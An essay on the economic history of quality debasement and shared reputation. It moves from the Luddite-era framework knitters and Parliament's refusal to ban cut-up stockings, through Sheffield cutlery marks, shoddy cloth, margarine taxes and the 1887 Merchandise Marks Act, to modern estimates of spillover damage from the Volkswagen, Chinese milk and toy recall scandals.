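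James Tarratt, a Nottingham lace manufacturer, supported the knitters on this point. He told the committee that single-press lace was effectively worthless after its first wash, and he asked for a ban. A ban would have limited what his own firm could make, so his testimony carries more weight than Large's. But according to Luddite Bicentenary's *25th May 1812*, he also admitted that single-press lace sold at a different price from other lace, which suggests that some buyers knew what they were getting. He agreed with the MPs that the closing of foreign markets was the "principal cause" of the trade's decay.

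Another knitter, Thomas Latham, blamed bad work for bringing the trade into disrepute, but his own evidence weakened that claim. According to Luddite Bicentenary's *14th May 1812*, he reported that his earnings had dropped from 18 or 20 shillings a week to 12 in about five years, while the retail price of the goods had not fallen as wages had. If buyers had lost faith in the trade, they would have paid less, as they do in the models of shared reputation. If shops were still getting close to the old prices, somebody between the knitter and the customer was keeping the difference. This could be an early stage of debasement, in which customers pay for good work, receive bad work and have not yet noticed, but they probably would have noticed within five years.

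In its report of 27 May, the committee nevertheless took the knitters' side. It named fraudulent work as the main cause of the decline and recommended a ban on single-press lace and cut-ups, according to Luddite Bicentenary's *27th May 1812*. It also wanted to end truck, the payment of wages in goods. Latham had described a man who was owed 48 shillings and received cloth, buttons and other things he could sell for only ten and a half. The MPs dismissed the old charter as a "dead letter" and noted that only one hosier had been willing to testify.

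The hosiers appeared in July 1812, and most of them denied that fraudulent goods existed. James Hooley, from Nottingham, admitted making cut-up gloves and said that he could not keep up with the demand. He saw no reason not to sell shoddy goods if people bought them (Luddite Bicentenary, *11th July 1812*). John Coltman of Leicester argued that cut-ups were selling abroad at three shillings a pair and that a British hosier who could not offer something equally cheap had "no chance" (Luddite Bicentenary, *13th July 1812*).

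These witnesses had an obvious interest in defeating the Bill, and another hosier had already given notice to all his pantaloon and breeches workers in case it passed. Still, steady sales are some evidence against fraud. Buyers learn a stocking's quality by wearing it, so a hosier who relies on deceiving them should run out of customers. The inference is weaker for exports, because the merchant who orders the stockings doesn't wear them.

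On 16 July the committee reversed much of its earlier advice, explaining that it had based the May report almost entirely on one side's evidence. Luddite Bicentenary's *16th July 1812* reprints the new report, which recommended removing the hosiery clauses from the Bill and keeping quality rules for lace. The MPs hoped the rules would make lace more serviceable and so encourage people to use more of it. They called the Bill an experiment and wanted it to lapse in 1815 unless Parliament renewed it. Cut-ups, which had started the riots, were no longer the main issue.

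### Why the Lords refused

The Lords rejected even this reduced version in a single afternoon, on 24 July. Luddite Bicentenary's *24th July 1812* reprints the debate. The Earl of Lauderdale, who had written a book on political economy, objected that the Bill would ban an article for its poor quality although it was "in great demand" at home and for export. He asked what the people of Nottingham would think of a law against worsted and thread stockings, passed in the belief that everyone would then wear silk. He wanted demand to regulate supply. He also opposed any minimum wage, arguing that masters would dismiss their workers in slack times rather than pay it.

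Lord Liverpool, the prime minister, quoted the French maxim *laisser faire* and credited machinery with Britain's lead in commerce. Lord Holland said he had visited countries where meddling laws had destroyed manufactures altogether. Lord Sidmouth, the home secretary, hoped that nobody would bring such a principle before the House again. Henson had expected this opposition, and had told his colleagues that their only opponents were "Dr Smith's Disciples", meaning the followers of Adam Smith.

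Lauderdale's argument is a good reply to the claim that cheap goods are worthless, but a much less complete reply to the claim of deception. Poor people who could not afford silk were better off with worsted, and banning it would have left many of them with bare legs. But nobody mistakes worsted for silk, whereas Large complained that manufacturers had passed off single-press lace as the best. If buyers could not tell the difference, their demand does not show that they would have knowingly chosen the inferior lace, just as buyers in Akerlof's market do not knowingly choose bad cars. Since the committee had advised dropping the hosiery clauses, Lauderdale was presumably defending lace, the product for which the evidence of deception was strongest.

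### A ban or a mark

The knitters tried again in 1819, and in March the Commons appointed a committee to examine their petition. Joseph Hume, a radical MP, warned the House not to raise hopes it could not satisfy, and pointed out that a similar committee in 1816 had sat for six weeks "to very little purpose". A Bill against cheap stockings followed.

Hume opposed the Bill on its second reading. According to Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, he predicted that it would put more than 3,000 people out of work. If Parliament wanted to encourage better hosiery, he said, "let a mark be fixed upon them by law". The economist David Ricardo, also an MP, said only that he did not altogether agree with the principle of the Bill and would speak later. Another member, Wilson, supported the Bill to protect the reputation of British manufactures on the continent.

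Hume made the remark in passing and did not develop it, but a mark would have dealt with the deception more precisely than a ban. With a legal mark on full-fashioned stockings, shoppers would have known which kind they were buying, and anyone who wanted the cheap kind could still have bought it. Cut-up workers would have kept their jobs. However, as the history of marks in other trades shows, somebody has to inspect the goods and punish forgers. A mark would also have helped the skilled knitters only if enough people were willing to pay more for the marked pair. If most people knew about cut-ups and preferred them at the price, it would not have helped.

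The Bill reached the Lords in June. According to Hansard, the Marquis of Lansdowne called the product the "web stocking" and said that hosiers had introduced it when the market was depressed, to employ men who would otherwise have had no work. He argued that banning it would not make people buy more expensive stockings, and that nothing in the evidence suggested it would. The Earl of Westmorland replied that this "spurious article" would ruin the whole manufacture unless Parliament prohibited it. The Lords rejected the Bill by 27 votes to 25.

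### What became of the trade

Nobody banned cut-ups, but shoddy goods did not destroy the trade. The number of stocking frames in use rose from 29,595 in 1812 to 48,482 in 1844, an increase of nearly two thirds. The amount of work grew by less because, according to Victoria County History's *The City of Leicester* (1958), middlemen spread too little work over too many frames so that they could collect a full week's rent on each.

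The knitters remained desperately poor. More than 25,000 of them signed a petition in 1843, and the government sent a commissioner, R. M. Muggeridge, to investigate. Many knitters who gave evidence blamed "spurious" hosiery, including "straight-down hose", which workers knitted straight and then shaped on a separate machine. Pay for a dozen stockings of one kind had fallen from 7s. 6d. in 1815 to 4s. 6d. in 1841. The Victoria County History doubts that weekly earnings fell as far as witnesses claimed, and suggests that earnings had hardly changed while the knitters' standard of living got worse.

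By the 1840s, knitters earned more per week on the wide frames that the Luddites had attacked than on the narrow frames they had defended. An 1843 estimate put weekly earnings at 11 or 12 shillings on a wide frame and 7 on a narrow one. A wide frame made several stockings at once, so a knitter could earn more per week even at a lower rate per pair. The knitters who stayed with plain narrow-frame work lost out to a more productive machine, and would have done so even if every cut-up stocking had been honestly labelled.

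Muggeridge's main explanation was that there were too many knitters. Poor families put their children to the frame because they had no other trade to offer them, and unemployed labourers could easily learn the common branches. He also recommended better designed and better made hosiery, and expected customers to insist on it. Yet one witness said that wages were still falling even though the goods were better "almost every week" and there was more work than the men could do.

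In 1847 Sir Henry Halford brought a Bill to the Commons that would have abolished frame rents and middlemen and made manufacturers record the wages they actually paid, but it did not mention cut-ups among its aims. Halford pointed out that deductions took 40 per cent of a knitter's gross earnings. Wynn Ellis, a member for Leicester, rejected a claim that Britain had lost several neutral markets by supplying inferior articles, and blamed foreign rivals with cheaper labour. According to a letter he read out, stocking makers around Chemnitz, in Saxony, earned between 2s. 6d. and 3s. 6d. a week. Hansard also records him telling the House that foreigners could sell in Britain if they made better and more fashionable goods. If he was right, the Saxons were winning on price, and buyers had not left Nottingham and Leicester for better goods. But he was arguing against regulation, and he gave no evidence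 from buyers.

### The case against the hosiers

In 1811 the Nottingham Review claimed that the goods were poor, that they deceived buyers, that they gave the whole trade a bad name, and that this was destroying it. The claim of poor quality is well supported for single-press lace, since a manufacturer confirmed it. The claim of deception is plausible, though it rests largely on the knitters' word. Nobody seems to have tested how long a cut-up stocking lasted compared with a fashioned one, and hosiers sold cut-ups openly for decades.

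Even if the goods were bad and buyers did not know it, other causes could explain most of the distress. The timing fits the blockades. The Orders in Council, Britain's trade war against Napoleon, began in 1807, the year that Large remembered as prosperous, and in 1809 the United States closed its ports to British ships. Large thought the closed markets had led hosiers to adopt their new practices. John Blackner, a knitter of 32 years' experience, partly agreed. In his account, in Luddite Bicentenary's *15th May 1812*, quality slipped first and sales shrank, and then hosiers brought in cut-ups to make more profit on what they still sold. Large, Blackner and Lansdowne, in his remark of 1819, were on different sides of the question, but all three described cheap work at least partly as a result of bad trade. A hosier with few orders has more reason to skimp on quality, so shoddy goods and poverty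 would appear together even if the goods had not harmed the trade's reputation.

Knitters were still poor thirty years after the war, which the blockades cannot explain. The supply of frames and workers is a better explanation. After the Peace of Amiens in 1802, people with no connection to the trade bought frames to rent out, because a frame earned its owner money whether or not the knitter had work. By 1812, according to Edward Allen, another knitter who testified, unapprenticed workers were two thirds of the workforce in the Midlands. When many knitters compete for work and all owe rent on Saturday, they will accept low piece rates. Falling piece rates were therefore at least as much a result of overcrowding as a separate cause of distress. Changing fashion also hurt the makers of long stockings. One MP joked in 1847 that Halford's Bill would require everyone to go back to knee breeches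 and white hose.

This overcrowding resembles the cheap entry in Rouvière and Soubeyran's model, but here it lowered wages directly, through competition for work, whether or not customers distrusted the goods. The knitters linked overcrowding to quality, arguing that untrained workers made bad goods, which spoiled the market. The ban they wanted would have reduced the number of workers who could compete with them. That is a reason to treat their account of quality with caution, though it doesn't prove the account false.

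The least certain part of their case is what buyers thought. The committee of 1812 heard from knitters and hosiers, who were all on the selling side. According to Luddite Bicentenary's *16th May 1812*, John Green, a knitter for fifty years, told it that poor lace was destroying the trade's reputation, but a seller's opinion of why customers stay away is weak evidence. Wilson's worry in 1819 about the character of British goods abroad, and the claim of 1847 about neutral markets, are also second-hand. The most useful witness was John Wallbank, a London knitter. According to Luddite Bicentenary's *20th May 1812*, he complained that London's makers of fleecy hosiery could not compete with far inferior and very cheap goods from Nottingham. He may have been right about the quality, but his customers were leaving London's hosiery for Nottingham's, which is unlikely if Nottingham's reputation was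 putting them off.

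## How did other trades fight cheap imitations, and what worked?

The framework knitters asked Parliament to ban cut-up stockings, but it never did. Other trades had more success. Sheffield cutlers won a legal mark for forged blades, American dairy farmers got a tax on margarine, and British manufacturers got a law against false marks of origin. Opponents of shoddy, cloth made with recycled wool, relied mainly on insults. Overall, rules seem to have worked better when they let people keep buying the cheap product under its own name, but even a sensible rule did little when nobody enforced it.

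### The argument about guilds

A craft guild was an association of the masters of one trade in one place, who had the exclusive right to practise it there. Guilds across Europe set standards for their goods, and their inspectors seized or defaced work that fell short. Historians have argued at length about how to tell which guild rules protected buyers and which protected sellers.

Epstein (2008), in *Craft guilds in the pre‐modern economy*, defended guilds and argued that buyers needed a minimum standard because it reduced the variation in quality. Ogilvie, in *Can We Rehabilitate the Guilds?*, answers that buyers only need to know what quality they are getting, even if it is low. A minimum standard removes the goods that poor people are most likely to want. Tocqueville noticed in 1840 that nearly all watches had been good when only the rich had them, and that few were worth much now that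 everybody had one.

Many guilds banned unsealed goods, which suggests to Ogilvie that they were trying to keep out cheaper competitors. By her reasoning, a guild that wanted only to inform buyers would have put its seal on goods that met the standard and let people buy cheaper goods without it.

Much of Ogilvie's evidence comes from weavers of worsted, a woollen cloth, in the German territory of Württemberg between the late sixteenth and late eighteenth centuries. Their guild often fined members for poor work, but the fines were lower than for any other kind of offence, and merchants soon began inspecting the cloth themselves when they bought it. Both a vigilant inspector and a useless one might impose many fines, but the small fines and the merchants' own inspections suggest that the guild did not control quality effectively. In the same period, producers in the West Riding of Yorkshire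 built Europe's most successful worsted industry on what Ogilvie calls "cheap and nasty" cloths, without guild controls on quality.

Epstein objected that Ogilvie treated Württemberg as typical of Europe and underestimated guilds in England and the Low Countries. *Rehabilitating the guilds* (Ogilvie, 2008) called these criticisms baseless and added that an institution's long survival does not show that it was efficient. *Information asymmetries and craft guilds in pre‐modern markets* (Caracausi, 2016) examines quality disputes in Italy and describes a high-quality urban textile industry that checked work through private market relationships and fair penalties. This kind of monitoring need not depend on a guild's power to exclude people.

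Ogilvie's test leaves out shared reputation. Cheap goods sold under a town's name can still hurt the town's careful sellers, but stopping those goods from using the name is enough to prevent that.

### The cutlers' hammer

The Cutlers' Company of Sheffield worked much like a guild. Parliament set it up in 1624 and required every blade to have a steel edge. Each master registered a mark, and six officers called Searchers could enter workshops to look for "deceitful wares". *‘Deceitful Wares’* (Unwin, 2008) uses the Company's records to trace its long and mostly unsuccessful struggle against cast iron.

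Cutlers forged a blade by heating a bar of steel, hammering it into shape on an anvil, then hardening and grinding it. Pouring molten iron into a mould was far quicker, but cast iron is brittle and makes a bad knife. Some makers polished their cast-iron blades, stamped them as steel and gave them ivory handles like those on the best knives, so buyers discovered the deception only when they used them.

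In 1779 the Searchers found 64 cast forks in the warehouse of two brothers, Thomas and Ebenezer Parker. The Company fined both men for refusing to let the Searchers in, but apparently not for the forks. The next year it banned cast blades and forks, with a fine of ten shillings for each one. Richard Kent paid £51 in 1783 for 102 fork blades. He then said he hadn't known about the rule, and the Company voted 21 to 8 to refund £41. His refund fits Ogilvie's argument that trades which regulate themselves are reluctant to punish their own members. By 1800 the Company had given up on the ban, because it had authority only in and around Sheffield and the casting would move elsewhere.

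Parliament had already tried regulating how goods were described instead of the goods themselves. The *Metal Button Act 1796* restricted the use of "gilt" and "plated" on buttons, after complaints that the trade in them had "greatly diminished" at home and abroad. The cutlery Act of 1819 took the same approach. A group of Sheffield men had campaigned for it without the Company's leadership. They originally wanted to ban all marks on cast-iron goods, but the House of Lords decided that letting forged blades carry a hammer mark would protect buyers well enough. The Act also made it an offence to stamp goods with a false description of their quality.

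The law easily passes Ogilvie's test, because anyone could still make or buy a cast-iron knife. It protected the cutler's claim to have forged a blade, and Joseph Hume suggested roughly the same protection for stockings that year.

People who lied were hard to catch, so the bill offered a reward to workmen who informed on their employers. According to Hansard, one MP, Denman, feared that this would encourage false accusations, and Stuart Wortley replied that everyone who had worked on the bill thought it would be ineffectual without the reward. Stuart Wortley had a point, because a workman, unlike a customer, can see how his master makes a knife. Even so, nobody brought a case for 24 years.

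In 1843 an informer named John Shaw reported two manufacturers, Samuel Naylor and William Sanderson, for selling cast-iron knives marked "shear steel", a good forging steel. The court heard that a gross of blades (144) cost £4 19s. 6d. to cast and would have cost £16 to forge. A maker who got the forged price for cast blades gained about 18 shillings a dozen. The fine was £5 a dozen, so cheating was profitable unless he expected to be caught with at least roughly one batch in five, or one in seven if he also lost the goods. Naylor said the practice was 20 to 50 years old and that many people did it every day.

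The magistrates fined Naylor £417 10s. and Sanderson £1,395, and men smashed the knives on anvils before a cheering crowd. But the punishment seems to have been reduced afterwards. By law the poor of the parish should have received a third of the fines, about £604, but they received less than £34 after legal costs.

The campaigners also wanted to save jobs. G. Calvert Holland, a Sheffield physician, calculated in 1842 that twenty men and boys could cast as many forks in a week as five hundred could forge. He also reported that the number of blade forgers had fallen from 450 to 180. An honest mark would not have brought most of those jobs back if customers were content with cast forks, since a fork doesn't need a cutting edge.

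It is unclear whether cast iron damaged Sheffield's name. One magistrate said it would ruin the town, and Holland feared the same, but neither had evidence from customers. Foreign makers were copying Sheffield marks in the late eighteenth century, when casting was already widespread, and they would have had little reason to if buyers distrusted the name.

### Devil's dust

Shoddy was cheap because its makers used old cloth. A machine tore woollen rags into fibres, which manufacturers mixed with new wool and spun again. Strictly, "shoddy" meant the fibre from soft rags such as stockings, while the shorter fibre from hard felted cloth was called mungo. *The West Riding Recovered Wool Industry, ca. 1813-1939* (Malin, 1979) estimates that between about 1855 and 1914 recovered wool added 30 to 50 per cent to the weight of clean wool used in Britain.

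W. B. Ferrand, the MP for Knaresborough in Yorkshire, attacked the trade in the Commons in March 1842. The Spectator's *Devil's Dust* reported his description of mills where the air was so thick with dust that people three yards apart could not see each other. Workers called the dust "devil's dust", and the name came to be used for the cloth too. A month later Ferrand demanded a select committee on this and other trades, citing laws against falsely made cloth that went back to Richard II. He read out a letter about a Leeds manufacturer who ground up old stockings and mixed them into blue cloth, which let him "undersell his honest neighbours".

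Ferrand made several largely unrelated complaints about the trade. He said it deceived buyers, used filthy rags, mistreated its workers and took business from British sheep farmers. The last complaint would have been just as true if every coat had been honestly labelled. The *Leeds Mercury* replied that a useful though inferior cloth was nothing to complain of, and that stopping the rag machines would put some 4,000 people out of work.

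Some deception certainly happened. While the newspapers were printing Ferrand's speeches, a Leeds shop advertised broadcloth from five shillings a yard, "warranted perfect", when good broadcloth cost about thirty. Anyone in the trade would have known from the price that it was not pure wool, but an ordinary customer might not have. Malin puts much of the blame on merchants and shopkeepers, who dictated the price and look of the cloth. Manufacturers had no control over what these sellers told customers. Malin judges that only a small proportion of manufacturers deliberately made very bad cloth.

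The attacks were famous. Disraeli and Carlyle took up the phrase, and Engels warned German readers that a workman's Sunday coat made of such cloth would be threadbare in a fortnight. But their effect is hard to see in the figures. The estimated use of shoddy and mungo was flat from about 1835 to 1844, before and after Ferrand spoke, and Malin thinks the depressed trade of the 1840s and cheap cotton mattered more than the attacks. Samuel Jubb, a manufacturer in Batley, the centre of the trade, thought the criticism might have hurt business for a while and then helped it by making people curious.

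In 1860 Jubb published a history of the shoddy trade that described 22 kinds of cloth containing shoddy or mungo, some with their prices, and the garments tailors made from them. Jubb admitted that manufacturers had sold defective goods and told them to stop, which seems to have alarmed some colleagues. Malin regards the book as a serious answer to the charge of deception. It could help merchants and journalists, but a customer looking at a coat in a shop still couldn't tell what was in it.

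Buyers with their own inspectors did not always fare better. The Board of Ordnance, which bought cloth and blankets for the army, had rules against shoddy, but in 1838 one manufacturer complained that a rival had got round them by befriending the inspectors. By 1871, according to Hansard's *Cloth Contracts for the Army*, the Huddersfield Chamber of Commerce was telling the War Office that Yorkshire made no low or medium army cloth without some shoddy or mungo in it.

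A demonstration in 1903, reported in a newspaper digitised by the New Zealand archive Papers Past, shows how much an honest label could still have told people. The speaker held up two black cloths with the same pattern and finish, one of pure wool at 4s. 9d. a yard and the other of shoddy at 1s. 10d. The shoddy was more attractive to an inexperienced eye, but he claimed that it had less than a third of the wear. If so, it was a slightly worse bargain even at 39 per cent of the price, although somebody with only two shillings might still have preferred it to nothing. He was campaigning against adulteration, so he may have exaggerated the difference in wear.

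### Taxing margarine

Margarine, invented in France in 1869, reached the United States in the 1870s. Early makers churned it from beef fat, and it cost less than butter. Dairy farmers said dealers were passing it off as butter, and makers did colour it yellow. Dairy organisations lobbied Congress and the state legislatures. According to the Minnesota Historical Society's *Minnesota’s Margarine Battles, 1885–1975*, Minnesota banned making or selling margarine in 1885, and two years later the governor announced that sales had almost stopped.

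Congress taxed margarine at two cents a pound under an Act that President Cleveland signed on 2 August 1886 (Lane, 2022, *Stomping the Margarine*). The Act also defined butter, which protected the name, and required makers to brand and stamp margarine. According to the National Archives' *I Can’t Believe It’s Not Oleomargarine* (2015), a dealer who knowingly took in unbranded margarine for sale faced a $50 fine, or $100 if the maker had not paid the special tax. The Commissioner of Internal Revenue was to appoint a chemist and a microscopist to help with enforcement, support that Sheffield's Searchers never had.

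The branding rules and the laboratory would have been enough to deal with fraud. The tax also fell on margarine that grocers sold honestly, and it even made fraud more profitable, since a dealer who sold unstamped margarine as butter avoided the two cents.

Supporters of the bill were open about wanting to destroy margarine. In the debate, which Encyclopedia Dubuque quotes, one compared it to counterfeit money. A New York congressman mocked the bill by proposing a tax on chicken incubators to protect "the great American hen". George Tillman of South Carolina said that margarine made from good materials tasted better than butter. Selling an imitation as the real thing damages a trade's reputation only when the imitation disappoints people, so if Tillman was right, a family that bought margarine as butter had overpaid but would have had no reason to think worse of butter.

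The later rules focused on colour. A bill in the Congressional Record (1901) would have prevented states from banning margarine that was openly sold as margarine, in a distinct form and without colouring that made it look like butter. It would also have cut the tax on uncoloured margarine to a quarter of a cent a pound. The bill would have helped buyers who wanted the cheap product and given them a reliable sign of what it was.

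There is a reasonable argument for banning yellow margarine. A stamp on the tub informs only the buyer, while a difference in colour also informs a lodger who eats the margarine at a boarding house. But many people bought white margarine and coloured it yellow at home. They knew it was not butter, so the ban gave them extra work and no information. Some state laws required margarine to be pink, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The 1870s Dairy Lobby Turned Margarine Pink So People Would Buy Butter*, although leaving it white would have been enough to distinguish it from butter.

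Dupré (1999), in *If It's Yellow, It Must Be Butter*, analyses the American and Canadian margarine rules as the work of interest groups. Canada was stricter for longer, and Quebec still banned yellow margarine when Dupré wrote.

Accounts differ on whether the federal tax ended in 1950 or 1951. According to the Georgia Public Policy Foundation's *The Bitter Battle Over Bogus Butter*, the country was making about as much margarine as butter by the late 1950s and twice as much in the 1980s, though butter was ahead again by 2010. The foundation is a free-market think tank that opposes such taxes, and margarine might have gained ground without the repeal. Still, millions of people were choosing margarine sold under its own name, which is hard to explain if its earlier sales had depended mainly on deception.

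### Knives marked Sheffield

Germany's bad reputation in the 1870s came partly from Franz Reuleaux, a German engineer who was his country's commissioner at the Philadelphia World's Fair of 1876. In a letter to a Berlin newspaper, he called the exhibition a heavy defeat for Germany and reported that critics summed up the principle of German industry as "billig und schlecht" (cheap and bad). *Cheap and Nasty* (Bonnell, 2001) describes the uproar that followed, in which factory owners blamed the workers and the socialist press blamed capitalists and militarism.

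The verdict rested on the opinions of Reuleaux and the American press, not of customers, and Reuleaux later exempted iron goods and most machinery. But few people in Germany defended the quality of the rest. A Berlin machine maker named Schlickeysen argued that because German firms were free to copy one another's inventions, a firm that developed something better could not keep the benefit, so everybody competed on price. This incentive resembles the one in Winfree and McCluskey's model of a shared reputation. Reuleaux urged manufacturers to raise quality instead of cutting prices. He had also been among those working for a national patent law, which Germany passed in 1877.

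British manufacturers complained that foreign firms were putting British names on their goods. The *Merchandise Marks Act 1887* made it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to forge a trade mark or to describe goods falsely, including where they came from, how they were made and what they were made of. A merchant who sold shoddy as pure wool was breaking the law, but the Act did not require sellers to disclose that cloth contained shoddy.

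Section 16 of the Act kept out foreign goods that bore a British trader's name or mark, or the name of a British place, unless they also clearly stated which country they came from. A German knife with only a German name on it needed no label. Popular histories often wrongly say that the Act forced foreign countries to label everything they sent to Britain, and DW's *'Made in Germany'* (2012) repeats this.

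In practice the rule reached further. Howard Payn's 1888 guide to the Act, reprinted in German History Intersections' *“Made in Germany” was Made in Britain (1887)*, advised that English words on goods from a country that spoke another language counted as a claim that they were British-made. Even "patent", "warranted" or "& Co." called for a statement such as "manufactured in Germany". An exporter who wanted British shoppers to understand the packet would have had to add one. American goods could use English freely, so the burden fell mainly on continental rivals.

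The government itself gave reputation as its reason. In a memorandum of August 1887, the Board of Trade, the department responsible for commerce, wrote that "trading communities suffer much injury to their commercial reputation" when their own members import inferior goods made elsewhere. A Sheffield merchant who stamped his own name on cheap foreign knives, for example, would harm the town's reputation. An international conference in Rome had proposed letting such goods through if the owner of the name consented. Britain refused, because the owner's consent does not protect other traders who share the town's name. The harm to those traders is a reputation externality, and a rule that ignores the owner's consent addresses it well.

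The Foreign Office had requested the memorandum to explain the Act to other countries, so its author had good reason to make the Act sound impartial. The historian Werner Abelshauser told DW that the Act was aimed particularly at Germany. Whatever the motive, the Act imposed no tariff or ban on German goods that were honestly labelled. Of the laws considered here, this Act and the cutlery Act come closest to simply informing buyers. The information was about origin, though, so a buyer who took "Germany" to mean "bad" could easily be wrong about a particular knife.

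### When the cheap product gets better

A mark of this kind records how, where or from what the goods were made. Buyers use this information as a guide to quality, but it can stop being a good guide while still being true.

The cutlers' hammer distinguished forged steel from brittle iron. During the nineteenth century, drop stamps, machines that shape hot metal under a falling weight, spread through the cutlery trade. Steel blades made this way don't have the brittleness that the hammer was meant to expose. Some makers still forged by hand until the end of the twentieth century, and Unwin notes how many blades carried the boast "hand forged". Those words would have helped buyers avoid cast iron, but when the alternative is a machine-forged blade, they mostly describe a craft that some customers like to support.

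The reputation of shoddy, or recycled wool, got worse while the product got better. According to Malin, "shoddy" changed from a technical noun to a general insult in the 1840s. By 1868 *Chambers's Encyclopaedia* was calling the finish of shoddy cloth surprisingly good, though it admitted that people were still prejudiced against it. Some of the prejudice was sensible, because cloth that looked better did not necessarily wear better. Better finishing also made it easier for merchants to pass the cloth off as pure wool. Cole found in *Adulteration Of Fabrics*, a trade dictionary, that hardly a yard of cheap cloth in the United States was without shoddy. A manufacturer who used it well had little to gain from telling anybody.

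Between 1708 and 1772, about twenty Sheffield cutlers registered marks that included the word "London", then the more prestigious source of knives. They stopped when Sheffield knives were good enough that using another town's name no longer helped. Makers in Solingen, the German cutlery town, then began to imitate Sheffield marks, and one registered the word "CHIFFILD".

Britain's Merchandise Marks Act of 1887 made it risky for German makers to put Sheffield names on their knives, and "Made in Germany" eventually became a recommendation. The Act probably contributed to this by accident. When a good Solingen knife carried a Sheffield name, satisfied customers credited Sheffield, so German makers as a group had little to gain from improving. Once the knives were labelled as German, buyers could credit German makers for good work as well as blame them for bad work.

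It is hard to say how much the label itself achieved. Reuleaux's campaign and the patent law came ten years before it, and German heavy industry already had a good name in 1876. If German knives had stayed bad, customers would presumably have taken the label as a sign of poor quality, as British manufacturers hoped.

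## How large is the damage where economists have measured it?

In the two scandals that economists have measured best, sellers not known to be involved lost between a third and three quarters of the sales they would otherwise have expected. Studies of toys and eBay found the same kind of damage, though it is harder to measure. The large figures all come from sudden, shocking events, so they may not predict the damage to a trade that slowly fills with mediocre work.

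### Distrust or a fall in demand?

In September 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. BMW and Mercedes-Benz had no part in that fraud, but they shared the "Made in Germany" label, which had long been a selling point. Comparing their sales before and after the news would not show how much the scandal hurt them, because car sales also change for other reasons.

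Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023), in *Firms and Collective Reputation*, used two methods to measure how the Volkswagen emissions scandal affected other German carmakers. The first, difference-in-differences, compares the change in their sales with the change at non-German makers over the same period, so that anything affecting the whole car market cancels out. The second is a model of what buyers will pay for different features of a car. It separates three effects on BMW's sales: some buyers turned against German makers, some turned against diesel engines (which BMW and Mercedes-Benz also sold), and some who would have bought a Volkswagen bought a BMW instead.

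Bachmann and colleagues estimate that the loss of reputation lowered the value buyers put on the other German makers' cars by $2,057 on average, and cut annual sales by 34.6 per cent. In the first version of the paper, they put the net loss to BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart, after all three effects, at about 105,000 vehicles worth $5.2 billion. That is roughly $49,500 a car, so $2,057 is about 4 per cent of the price. Such a small drop in value could cut sales by a third only if buyers switch makes very readily. This is plausible for expensive cars with close substitutes, but the sales estimate then depends heavily on how well the model captures switching.

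Some of these buyers may also have suspected BMW and Mercedes-Benz themselves of cheating. In 2020 Daimler, which owned Mercedes-Benz, agreed to pay about $1.5 billion to settle American claims that it had cheated with its diesels too. If a firm loses sales because buyers correctly suspect its own conduct, the loss is not a reputation externality, and economists cannot separate the two kinds of loss using sales figures.

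The Chinese milk scandal of September 2008 did far more harm. Suppliers had watered down milk and added melamine, a nitrogen-rich industrial chemical. Standard tests estimated protein from nitrogen, so the diluted milk passed. By December four infants had died and 51,900 children had gone to hospital.

The news broke in the month that the bank Lehman Brothers failed, and world trade shrank soon afterwards. To separate the effect of the news from that of the wider slump, Bai, Gazze and Wang (2019), in *Collective Reputation in Trade*, compared dairy with other Chinese export industries, using customs records from 2000 to 2013. They used official inspection lists to divide dairy exporters into firms with contaminated products, firms that inspectors had cleared and firms that had not been inspected. The contaminated firms' export revenue fell by 84 per cent relative to the national trend. The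 fall for the other firms was 64 per cent as large, or about 54 per cent.

Other methods in the same study give a fall of between 50 and 74 per cent in dairy exports, excluding the contaminated products. The highest figure comes from comparing dairy with a weighted mix of other industries whose exports had followed a similar path before the scandal. Half of the mix was arms and ammunition, and Bai and colleagues admit that the weights make little economic sense. They also ran the calculation on the other industries, as if each had suffered a scandal in 2008. Out of 76, four showed a larger drop than dairy, so a gap this big would appear by chance about one time in fifteen.

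China's dairy exports were still down in 2010 and settled near their level of 2004 to 2006. Government bans caused part of the loss, because more than a third of the exports before the scandal had gone to places that then banned them, including Taiwan, the European Union and the United States. The EU kept its ban until 2015. Bans stop careful and careless exporters alike, and they may owe as much to protectionism as to fear. When Bai and colleagues left out the countries with bans, contaminated firms still lost more than other dairy exporters. But that check only compares the two groups, so it doesn't show how much of the loss they shared came from bans.

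Bai and colleagues also calculated how much dairy each exporter's usual customer countries bought from everywhere except China, to account for countries that were simply buying less milk. With this adjustment and a smaller sample, the contaminated firms' extra loss shrank by more than half and was no longer clearly different from zero. The gap between these firms and the others is therefore less certain than the headline figure of 84 per cent suggests.

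The US product safety agency issued 276 recalls of toys and other children's products in 2007, 80 per cent more than in 2006, according to *The Consumer Response to the 2007 Toy Recalls*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Many involved lead paint, and almost all the recalled toys came from China. Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2012), in *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects*, compared each manufacturer's sales of the kinds of toy it had recalled with its sales of other toys. This comparison removes the effect of anything that changed sales across the whole firm or across all toys, and sales of the recalled kinds still fell relative to the others.

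Toy makers that had recalled nothing also lost sales, and Freedman and colleagues call these losses large. This result is harder to interpret because the losses were industry-wide, leaving no unaffected toy makers for comparison. An American recession also began during the Christmas season of 2007, and parents short of money would have bought fewer toys regardless of lead. Share prices showed industry-wide losses too, but investors react to recessions as well as scandals.

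### Whom buyers blame

After the toy recalls, manufacturers that had recalled one kind of toy suffered no special loss on their dissimilar toys, but even rivals with clean records lost sales. Parents apparently blamed toys in general, or Chinese-made toys, more than they blamed individual manufacturers.

China's exports of food other than dairy did not fall measurably, although they carried the same country label and the scandal was about food. The shared label hurt exports only where buyers thought the products were alike in the respect that worried them.

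The damage was smaller where people knew more about which firms were to blame. Chinese newspapers usually printed the full list of firms with contaminated products, 22 of them after the first round of inspections, while foreign reports usually did not. To measure what people abroad knew, Bai and colleagues compared Google searches for "Sanlu", the company at the centre of the scandal, with searches for "2008 Chinese milk scandal". People in Japan, New Zealand and the Netherlands, among other places, searched relatively often for the company, while Americans, Britons and Australians tended to search for the scandal in general. The extra loss on the kinds of dairy product involved was about three times as large in the second group of countries as in the first, where it was not clearly different from zero. The countries differ in other ways, but the pattern fits the idea that traceability protects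 innocent firms.

Dairy firms that government inspectors had declared clean did no better abroad than firms that nobody had inspected. Foreign customers may never have heard the results, or they may have distrusted the government that announced them. Few exporters had been cleared, so the estimate is imprecise and does not rule out a benefit.

New exporters suffered more than established ones, presumably because longstanding customers had years of good deliveries to weigh against the news. The supply chain also mattered, especially where dairies did not own the farms and bought from many scattered suppliers, so that even customers who knew the brand didn't know whose milk they were buying.

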